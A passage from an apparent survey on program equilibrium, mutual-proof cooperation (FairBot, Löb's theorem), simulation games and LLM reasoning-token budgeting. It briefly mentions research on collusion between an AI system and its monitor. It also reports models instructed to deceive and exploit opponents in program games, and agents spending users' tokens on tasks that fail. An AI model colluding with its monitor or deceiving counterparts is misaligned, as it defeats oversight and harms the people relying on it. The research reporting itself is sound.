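Capraro and Halpern also cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more in public goods games and to litter less. They suggest that the eyes make people feel more transparent. But in 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues concluded from two meta-analyses that such pictures do not make people more generous. Even if the effect were reliable, it would fit the worry about onlookers better than the original model, in which the other player notices a change of plan and defects.

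A third line of evidence concerns the assumption that people start out intending to cooperate. Rand and colleagues found that people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait, which suggests that cooperation is the default. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, explain that this finding is disputed because many subjects missed the deadline and the effect appeared only when researchers excluded them. Slow subjects may differ from quick ones, so excluding them from one group may make the two groups less comparable. Isler and colleagues devised improved tests, and the results supported the original finding.

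*Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports, by contrast, that extreme time pressure made people's choices more selfish. It also questions whether people can apply everyday habits to an unfamiliar game without effort, since they first have to recognise that the two situations are alike. Applying everyday beliefs may take effort for the same reason. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes another hypothesis, that generous choices take longer because the person has to consider the other player's payoffs as well as her own.

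Experience may not correct a mistaken *a*. A person who always cooperates never finds out how others would have responded if she had defected. Capraro and Halpern's translucent equilibrium therefore requires players to be right about how often others cooperate, but not about what would happen if they deviated. A person who sometimes defects could notice that others cooperate just as often when she defects. In Gächter and colleagues' first main experiment, cooperation tended to decline from one game to the next even though players received no feedback. Thinking about the game for longer may therefore be enough to weaken whatever makes people cooperate.

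Capraro and Halpern call for experiments to measure *a*. An experiment could ask people "How likely is the other player to cooperate?" and then "How likely would that be if you switched to defecting?" If a cooperator answers 60% and 36%, her *a* is 0.4. Gächter and colleagues asked only the first question.

Such answers would not distinguish an expectation of detection from quasi-magical thinking. An experimenter could separate the two by telling some players that the other player's choice is already final, without revealing it. The other player could then no longer react to a change of plan, so people who had cooperated for fear of detection should defect. Quasi-magical thinkers might well keep cooperating, since they never believed that their choice caused the other's.

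## Players who can read or simulate one another's programs

The people in these experiments could not detect one another's changes of plan, even if some of them felt they could. Computer programs can actually be transparent to one another, because one program can take another's code as input. Suppose each of the two firms writes a program to decide whether to cooperate or sue, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. A firm then has to change its code to change its plan, and the other firm's program can respond to that change.

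### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds a theory on this idea. Every player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and each program outputs a move or a lottery over moves. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. Unlike the programs in machine games, these can read each other, and running them does not reduce a player's payoff. According to *Program equilibrium* by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), the idea first appeared in a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard, who wrote about metagames).

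Tennenholtz's main example is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 3, two firms that both submit this program get 0 each. If firm 1 submits anything else, firm 2's program sues, and firm 1 gets at most −2. Both firms therefore cooperate in equilibrium, although they play only once.

A program takes the other program's text as input, not its move, which avoids circularity. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. If each shop's price instead depends only on the wording of the other's advertisement, every pair of advertisements determines both prices.

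### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz extended the example to a folk theorem. The players agree on an outcome and all submit the same program, which contains each player's part in that outcome and the harshest punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others punish her. Players can therefore sustain any individually rational outcome that they can reach by randomising independently. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one doesn't require patient players, because the game is played only once.

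Players who randomise independently cannot reach some good outcomes. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. They get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if both give up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each fights with probability *x*, each gets 2*x*² + 10*x*(1 − *x*) on average, which peaks at 3⅛ when *x* = ⅝. If they could toss one coin to decide who fights, each would average 5.

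Kalai and colleagues build such a coin into the commitments. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 along with her commitment. Adding the two numbers and dropping any whole part gives the result, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Player 1 gets the prize if the result is below ½. As long as one player picks her number evenly at random, the result is evenly random too, whatever the other submits. With this device, two players can sustain every individually rational outcome, including those that need a joint lottery. A player may also decline to commit, in which case her opponent's commitment can't respond to her move.

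Commitments of this kind don't require computers. Kalai and colleagues imagine a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or play without a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is then at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. But this depends on the short list of options. If there were also lawyers who cooperated only with tough ones, a spouse who expected to face such a lawyer should hire a tough one.

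### Punishments that nobody would choose

In the game where two players each announce a number from 1 to 4, both earn the lower number, and the player who announced the higher number earns an extra 0.5. Suppose both players submit a program that announces 2 against a copy of itself and 1 against any other program. Each earns 2, and a player who switched to a different program would earn at most 1.5, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

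Announcing 1 also hurts the punisher, so it would be an empty threat from a player who could still choose. This is why both announcing 4 is the only possible outcome for translucent players with common counterfactual belief of rationality. The program carries out the punishment because its owner can no longer change it.

Program equilibrium therefore supports more outcomes only if players are bound to the programs they choose. If a firm could replace its program after seeing the other's, its threats would be no more credible than an ordinary player's. Halpern and Pass add that the theory assumes everyone knows everyone's program, and that it is unclear how to define common belief in rationality for it.

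### Why exact copying is fragile

Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that Tennenholtz's program defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra comment. It also defects against the same rule written in a different programming language. Two firms that both want to cooperate would have to agree on every character of their programs beforehand.

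A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. No program can predict the behavior of every possible opponent, because Turing proved that no general method can tell even whether a program will ever stop. A player can only use a method that works for some opponents and is safe against the rest. Two such methods are searching for a proof of what the opponent will do and running the opponent's code.

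### Cooperation by proof

Critch's *FairBot* searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When *k* is large enough, FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a short proof exists. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

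Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Critch reports that everyone he had asked about this case, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, gave the wrong answer at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement *p*, if a proof system can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. A sound system therefore can't prove the quoted sentence when *p* is false, since it would then prove *p* too. This is surprising because the sentence seems safe to assume for every *p*.

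The proof has four steps.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *p*".
2. If *L* had a proof, the system could check it and so prove that *L* has a proof. Together with *L*, this would give a proof of *p*.
3. By assumption, *p* is true if it has a proof. So if *L* has a proof, then *p*. This is *L* itself, and the system has now proved it.
4. Since *L* has a proof, *p* follows.

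Let *p* be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Their code makes it easy to prove that if *p* has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's reasoning, *p* then has such a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

### Why the search must be finite

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. A program that searched without a limit would never move against an opponent that always defects, because it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. With the limit *k*, FairBot always stops. But the proof of cooperation must then fit within *k* characters, even though it is about programs that search all proofs up to that length.

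Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that the proof of cooperation fits within the limit when *k* is large. It fits because it only has to refer to the searches, not list them, and the number *k* takes few digits to write down. Critch's result also shows that two programs with different code and different limits cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and both search far enough.

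Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Earlier work had assumed that the system can confirm any proof with a second proof of proportional length. They proved a weaker bound, under which the second proof's length can be up to the 16th power of the first's. This bound is enough for the argument because the proofs grow only with the number of digits in *k*. If *k* is 10¹⁰⁰, it has 333 binary digits, and 333¹⁶ is about 10⁴⁰, far below *k*.

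Nobody would run FairBot as written, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters to search. Duclaux and colleagues call the search impractical and instead determine each outcome by proving what the programs would do. FairBot is safe from exploitation at any *k*, but it cooperates with its copy only when *k* is large enough for the theorem to apply.

### What a limited search misses

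The mirror image of FairBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. For large *k*, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, a question that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

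A limit on proof length also prevents programs from proving some true statements. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds none and defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true, but has no proof within the limit.

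FairBot can face the same difficulty with an opponent that cooperates with it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with everyone except FairBot's mirror image, which it tries to identify by running a search of its own. This search fails against FairBot, so the opponent cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must find a proof of at most *k* characters that a search of length *k* fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof would settle an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be. If no such proof exists, FairBot defects even though the opponent cooperates.

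### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

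When two copies of the program meet, each run ends the chain of simulations with probability ε, so a chain averages 1/ε runs. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains exceed 100. The last run cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players always cooperate. The program also stops against any opponent that runs it at most once before moving and does nothing else that could go on forever.

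To see when cooperation is stable, suppose firm 2 submits this program and firm 1 submits one that sues with probability *s*. Firm 2 then sues with probability (1 − ε)*s*, and firm 1's expected payoff is

*s* × *r* − (1 − ε)*s* × *p* = *s*(*r* − (1 − ε)*p*).

A firm gains nothing by suing if (1 − ε)*p* is at least *r*. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 3, this holds for any ε up to ⅔. The condition is the same as for the firms with leaky boards, with 1 − ε as the probability of a leak. Here the leak is a property of the programs, so firm 1 can verify it by reading firm 2's code.

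Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each simulation taking the place of an earlier round. He generalises the method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for single-round games.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) sets out the method's limits. The method doesn't work in general for three or more players. With three players, each run that doesn't stop has to simulate two opponents. If ε is 0.05, a run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs can grow without end. Having all the programs share a source of random numbers can solve this, because every run at the same depth can then stop on the same draw. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs with shared randomness, and show that without it, simulation can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

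### When simulating the opponent has a price

Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a simpler arrangement in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where only one player can simulate the other and doing so lowers the simulator's payoff by *c*. In the following example, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. She can also simulate the seller first and buy only if he is honest. The buyer's payoff comes first.

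| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer buys** | 2, 2 | −4, 4 |
| **Buyer walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer simulates first** | 2 − *c*, 2 | −*c*, 0 |

Without simulation, the seller would cheat a buyer who trusted him, so the buyer walks away and both get 0. With *c* = 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer simulates half the time and otherwise buys without simulating, and the seller is honest 90% of the time. The seller earns 2 on average whether he is honest or cheats, and the buyer earns 1.4 on average whether or not she simulates.

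Both players benefit when the simulation cost *c* is low. The seller cheats with probability *c*/4, which approaches 0 as *c* falls. It stays above 0 as long as *c* is positive, because a buyer who was sure the seller was honest would stop simulating. If *c* is above 4/3, the buyer can no longer gain by trading. For any positive *c*, there is also an equilibrium without trade. If someone paid the buyer a little to simulate, she would always do it, and the seller would always be honest.

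In other games, both players want simulation to be expensive. Suppose two partners can earn 3 each by collaborating, and one of them holds a password. If her partner learned it, he would steal from her, gaining 5 and leaving her with −5. She can also refuse to collaborate, which gives both 0. If he can't simulate her and has almost no chance of guessing the password, they collaborate. If he can learn the password by simulating her at a cost of 0.4, she collaborates only one time in five, and he simulates her three times in eight. He then averages 0.6 and she averages 0. Both would prefer simulation to cost more than 2, because stealing would then earn him less than collaborating.

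Simulation can harm the player who uses it. Suppose firm 1 earns 1 by staying out of a market. If it enters, it earns 3 when firm 2 has a small factory and 0 when firm 2 has a large one. With a small factory, firm 2 earns 1 if firm 1 enters and 3 if it doesn't. With a large factory, firm 2 earns 1 less in both cases. Without simulation, firm 2 builds a small factory and firm 1 enters. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which firm 2 builds a large factory because it expects firm 1 to simulate it and stay out. Firm 1 then earns 1 instead of 3, even though simulation is optional. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive.

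In Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv's *games with espionage*, a player buys noisy information about the opponent's choice, whereas a simulation reveals it exactly. Suppose the buyer can pay 0.4 for a report on the seller's choice that is right 80% of the time. If he were still honest 90% of the time, the report would be useless, because she would do better to buy from him even if it said he was cheating. He has to cheat more often for the report to be worth its price. In equilibrium he cheats 22% of the time, and she buys the report 71% of the time. The noise lowers her payoff from 1.4 to 0.67 and his from 2 to 1.71.

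### Seeing only part of a program

Players may also learn something about each other's programs without being able to acquire more information. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives probabilities for which program it faces. They prove that if each player can always change what her program does without changing what the opponent sees, equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs have the same outcomes as equilibria of the original game. Both firms therefore sue. For example, testing a program on sample inputs deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

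Duclaux and colleagues computed equilibria for eight short programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, including FairBot and its mirror image. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew that opponent's identity.

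Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information based on the programs' behaviour, no equilibrium had any cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative one existed at 0.48. With α = 0.5 the threshold was 0.14, and with α = 1 cooperation required complete transparency. In simulations where programs spread if they earned more than average, every population cooperated fully above the threshold and none did below it.

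These thresholds are specific to a set of eight programs, and some outcomes depend on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation that people would not want, such as collusion between an AI system and the system meant to monitor it.

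### Language models as programmers

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this field by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered this only to 84%, so the model wasn't just recognising familiar names. Smaller models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% when it was asked to reason this way.

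An accuracy of 88% means about 29 mistakes in 239 programs. The library's authors were not trying to mislead a reader, which made the test easier than a real program game, where a player who wants to exploit others has reason to write code that looks cooperative. The question also concerned only one very simple opponent, whereas a player in a program game needs to know how the other program will respond to her own.

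In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the *Coin Game*. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Each pair of copies played ten matches and could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

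According to another language model that judged the code, models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. They exploited the cooperative models only moderately and did not clearly outperform their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate competition among the three types, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers.

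Reading code may explain little of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves. Players in a ten-round game can reward and punish each other without seeing each other's code, and tit for tat was probably in the models' training data. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program could then base its move only on the other's code.

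The equilibria are also approximate in a weak sense. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to any other program, but the simulated competition compared only three sets of instructions given to one model.

Neither test shows how deployed language models would treat each other. The players exchanged short, fully visible scripts that fixed their behaviour for a whole match. A deployed model usually chooses its actions directly, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that an opponent typically can't see and couldn't read like a script. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) moves the theory closer to such systems by letting players choose lists of numbers instead of programs, with each player's behaviour depending continuously on both lists. It gives basic conditions under which these games have equilibria. To use another model's parameters in this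 way, a player would still need a method for predicting the model's behaviour from them.

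## Language models that budget their own reasoning

The language models in these tests wrote programs, but they are also programs themselves, and they use more computation when they produce more text. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. A *reasoning model* writes intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Every token takes time and costs money, so a longer chain is worthwhile only if it improves the answer enough.

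A user can control the length of a model's chain of thought by choosing an effort level or asking for a number of tokens. A developer can cut the chain off at a limit or train the model to write less. Otherwise, the model's own output determines where the chain ends. Asking for a length in the prompt may have little effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used 433 tokens on school arithmetic problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same either way.

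### Tokens as the cost of computation

In Halpern and Pass's terms, the model and its settings are the program, and the question is the input. The complexity function gives the number of tokens generated, which varies between runs because the model picks tokens partly at random. Utility is the value of the answer minus a penalty for the tokens used.

The match is exact when a developer trains a model with a length penalty. In *reinforcement learning*, software scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001, a right answer scores 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.95 after 500. The model's average score is its expected utility with a deduction for computation. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) distinguishes these gradual penalties from hard ones, which apply only when the chain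 of thought passes a fixed length. A large enough hard penalty works as a limit, like the loss of 10 for any program that takes more than 2²⁰ steps.

In other respects the match is loose. Halpern and Pass's agent picks the best program available, while training only improves one program step by step. Their agent also knows what resources each program uses. The tokens that a developer penalises may not be the ones that matter to the user. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that read files, run tools and edit software. Most of the cost came from the tokens the models read, because an agent rereads the growing record of its work at every step. A penalty on the length of the chain of thought would not count those tokens.

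### Rewarding reasoning for what it adds

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question *x*, a chain of thought *z* and the right answer *y*, the reward is

R = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ · *l*(*z*).

Here π is the probability that the model answers correctly, with the chain in the first term and without it in the second. The chain is *l*(*z*) tokens long, and γ is the penalty per token.

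Suppose the model has a 0.2 probability of being right if it answers immediately. One chain of reasoning raises this to 0.8 in 40 tokens, and another raises it to 0.95 in 100. With γ = 0.01, the first scores 1.39 − 0.40 = 0.99 and the second scores 1.56 − 1.00 = 0.56, so the shorter chain is better.

The reward differs from the value of computation in two ways. Russell and Wefald's agent estimates the benefit of thinking from its own beliefs, but this reward requires the right answer, which only the developer has. The developer therefore assesses the benefit during training, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer does for the mail sorter. The logarithm also distorts the benefit, because raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.1 earns 2.30, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 earns 0.69, although the second change produces many more right answers.

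In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning per question. The procedure keeps those with above-average rewards and trains the model to imitate them. The term log π(*y* | *x*) is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which ones the procedure keeps. Training therefore compares the chains with each other, and compares them with answering immediately only if one of the four is empty.

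This may explain why the smaller of De Sabbata and colleagues' two models wrote 72 tokens on average for questions that it could answer without reasoning. That length is surprising because they set γ at 0.1. If *l*(*z*) counts single tokens, the penalty for a chain of 72 tokens is 7.2, which is more than the reward gained by raising the answer's probability from 0.001 to 1.

They tested the method on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They mainly compared it with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning chains of any length that lead to right answers.

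| Model | Method | Accuracy score (%) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8 | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4 | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5 | 146 |

The new reward saved 23% and 32% of the tokens compared with STaR. The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margin of error.

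A model could save tokens by writing less on every question, without learning when reasoning helps. With the new reward, the smaller model's reasoning chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model the difference was 36% under both methods, so the reward shortened its chains without making their length depend more on difficulty.

### Later training methods

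De Sabbata and colleagues' models wrote a few hundred tokens per question, but later reasoning models often write thousands. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model whose first token selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning, each with its own token limit. This is close to choosing among three programs after seeing the input. The average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model used 76% fewer tokens without further training.

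Many methods give harder questions more tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length affects accuracy mainly on questions a model gets right only some of the time. The theory predicts this because extra thinking has no value when it won't change whether the answer is right. The paper's method compares several sampled answers to each question to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning would help. It improved first-attempt accuracy by up to 4% and cut reasoning length by 37%.

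In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) set a hard limit on tokens instead of penalizing their use. Their model answers three mathematics problems in a fixed order with a shared token budget. Before each problem, the model either skips it or predicts whether the solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. In training, it earns a point only if both the answer and the prediction are right.

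The table gives the average number of problems solved out of three, with the harder problems first.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Budget of 1,024 tokens | Budget of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Rewards for right answers with correct cost predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Predicting costs gave a clear advantage with the smaller budget but none with the larger one, where most of the improvement came from ordinary training.

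Better control of reasoning can involve more reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides what to work on next. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, the agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, and it used more of its available budget.

### What another 256 tokens are worth

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a controller that decides when the model should stop reasoning. To do this, the controller needs an estimate of the value of further tokens. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues for this separation because training a model to regulate its reasoning may disturb the reasoning.

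Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured how further reasoning changes a model's answers. They paused two small reasoning models after every 256 tokens on mathematics problems and made them answer. From each pause, they also ran four separate continuations of 256 tokens, each ending in a new answer. Continuing corrected Qwen3-8B's answer 26.6% of the time when it was wrong, and made it wrong 1.4% of the time when it was right. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%.

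If these averages hold and the current answer is wrong with probability *q*, continuing changes Qwen3-8B's chance of being right by

0.266*q* − 0.014(1 − *q*) = 0.28*q* − 0.014.

This is negative when *q* is below 0.05. A model that is more than 95% likely to be right should therefore stop even if there is no penalty for using tokens, unless reasoning for even longer would help. If the penalty for 256 tokens is 5% of the value of a right answer, the model should stop when *q* is below about 0.23.

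Chu and colleagues then let controllers divide a shared budget among many problems. A controller that estimated only whether the current answer was wrong raised accuracy, averaged over the budget, by 1.8% for Qwen3-8B and 1.6% for the DeepSeek model, compared with giving the problems equal turns. Controllers that also estimated whether an error could be corrected raised it by at most a further 0.7%, with no reliable gain for Qwen3-8B.

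Deciding whether to think further takes substantial computation here, which is the problem behind the regress argument. A controller can make this decision partly by checking whether four parallel runs agree on the answer. When Chu and colleagues counted the computation used by the extra runs, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy fell from 0.819 to 0.672. Looking only one step ahead also failed, as it does in the hidden-bit example. On small groups of problems, they gave a controller perfect knowledge of what the next 256 tokens would do. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 0.820 when the controller always took the best next step and 0.902 when it followed the best complete plan.

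### Too much reasoning and too little

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest chain of reasoning that leads it to the right answer. Any reasoning after that point is redundant or harmful. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget was about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level and 7,500 at the hardest.

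Accuracy can also fall as chains lengthen. In the same work, when the researchers did not control chain length, a model with 32 billion parameters was right 54.2% of the time with chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only 47.3% of the time with chains of 12,000 to 16,000. Harder problems lead to longer chains, which could explain this drop. But accuracy fell similarly, from 53.8% to 48.2%, when the researchers controlled the length.

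The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so it used tasks designed to produce one. On questions that test factual knowledge, extra reasoning often has no effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort with almost no change in accuracy.

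Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that models also abandon promising ideas too soon. In their study, as cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. But hard problems could cause both the switching and the failure, so the comparison doesn't establish that persisting would have helped.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that some frontier models used fewer tokens on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether more tokens could have solved the harder problems.

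In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by setting one token budget for a whole exam, so tokens used on one question were not available for the others. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value for each question. The models could answer in any order and skip questions.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, so later questions tended to get fewer. The correlation between a question's points and its tokens was only 0.11. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a separate budget of 40,960 tokens. When advised to plan ahead, most models attempted more questions but did not favour the valuable ones.

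Fan and colleagues also gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. With 20 questions, all seven models scored higher this way, by 5 points on average. With 5 questions, the models did slightly better when they divided the budget themselves. Separate prompts also prevent questions from interfering with each other, so poor budgeting may not account for the whole difference.

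### Can a model predict its own success and cost?

Halpern and Pass's agent assigns a probability to each result and running time of a program. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models can estimate their chance of success before they try a task. On 1,140 programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

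Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model should accept if its chance of success is above one half. If it estimates the chance at 70% when the truth is 40%, its estimate implies an average gain of $0.40, but it actually loses $0.20 on average. The models' choices were roughly what expected utility theory recommends given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from the estimates. This is a lenient test of rationality because the researchers inferred each model's utility function from the same choices. Some models learned from failure, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many.

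A model may contain better information about its chance of success than its behaviour reflects. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's internal activity, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would succeed. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on how hard people find the problem. However, the length of the model's reasoning followed how hard people find the problem more closely than it followed the model's own chance of failure.

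Models also predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues asked eight frontier models to estimate how many tokens they would need for software repairs. The estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model guessed too low. Part of the error is unavoidable because the same model can use very different amounts on the same task, so even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability for each amount. On average, the longest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest.

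In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested both kinds of prediction together. They gave 20 models sets of about 30 problems and, for each set, half the tokens the model had previously used to attempt every problem in it. The model had to decide in advance which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allot to each. A score of 0 means the plan did as well as a random order, and 1 means it did as well as a plan made with full knowledge of the model's earlier results and token use.

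The average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding, because a problem then scored nothing if its allocation was smaller than its recorded token use. The second score exaggerates how poor the models' plans were, since the random plans they were compared with never had to keep to an allocation. But the models' allocations were still worse than an equal split, which recovered 57% of the loss from making them binding when applied to the same selected problems.

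### Whose costs count

Whether a model reasons for the right length of time depends on whose costs the utility function includes. Suppose a longer chain of reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points and costs the user one cent. The longer chain is worth buying if she values a right answer at more than 50 cents. An engineer with a $100 question should want it, but someone settling a ten-cent bet should not. Training a model with a single fixed penalty per token does not teach it to treat these users differently.

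A developer that bills by the token earns more revenue from longer chains of reasoning, but for one that sells a flat subscription they are an added expense. Bai and colleagues note that users of coding agents usually pay even when the task fails. All eight models they tested used more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve than on tasks that all of them could. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

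The training penalty shapes the model but no longer applies once training ends, so the model then loses nothing in any obvious sense by writing another thousand tokens. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality fits this case better than an agent deciding whether more computation is worthwhile for itself, because the utility function used to evaluate the program comes from someone else. A model could be close to optimal for the developer's training score and still waste a particular user's money.

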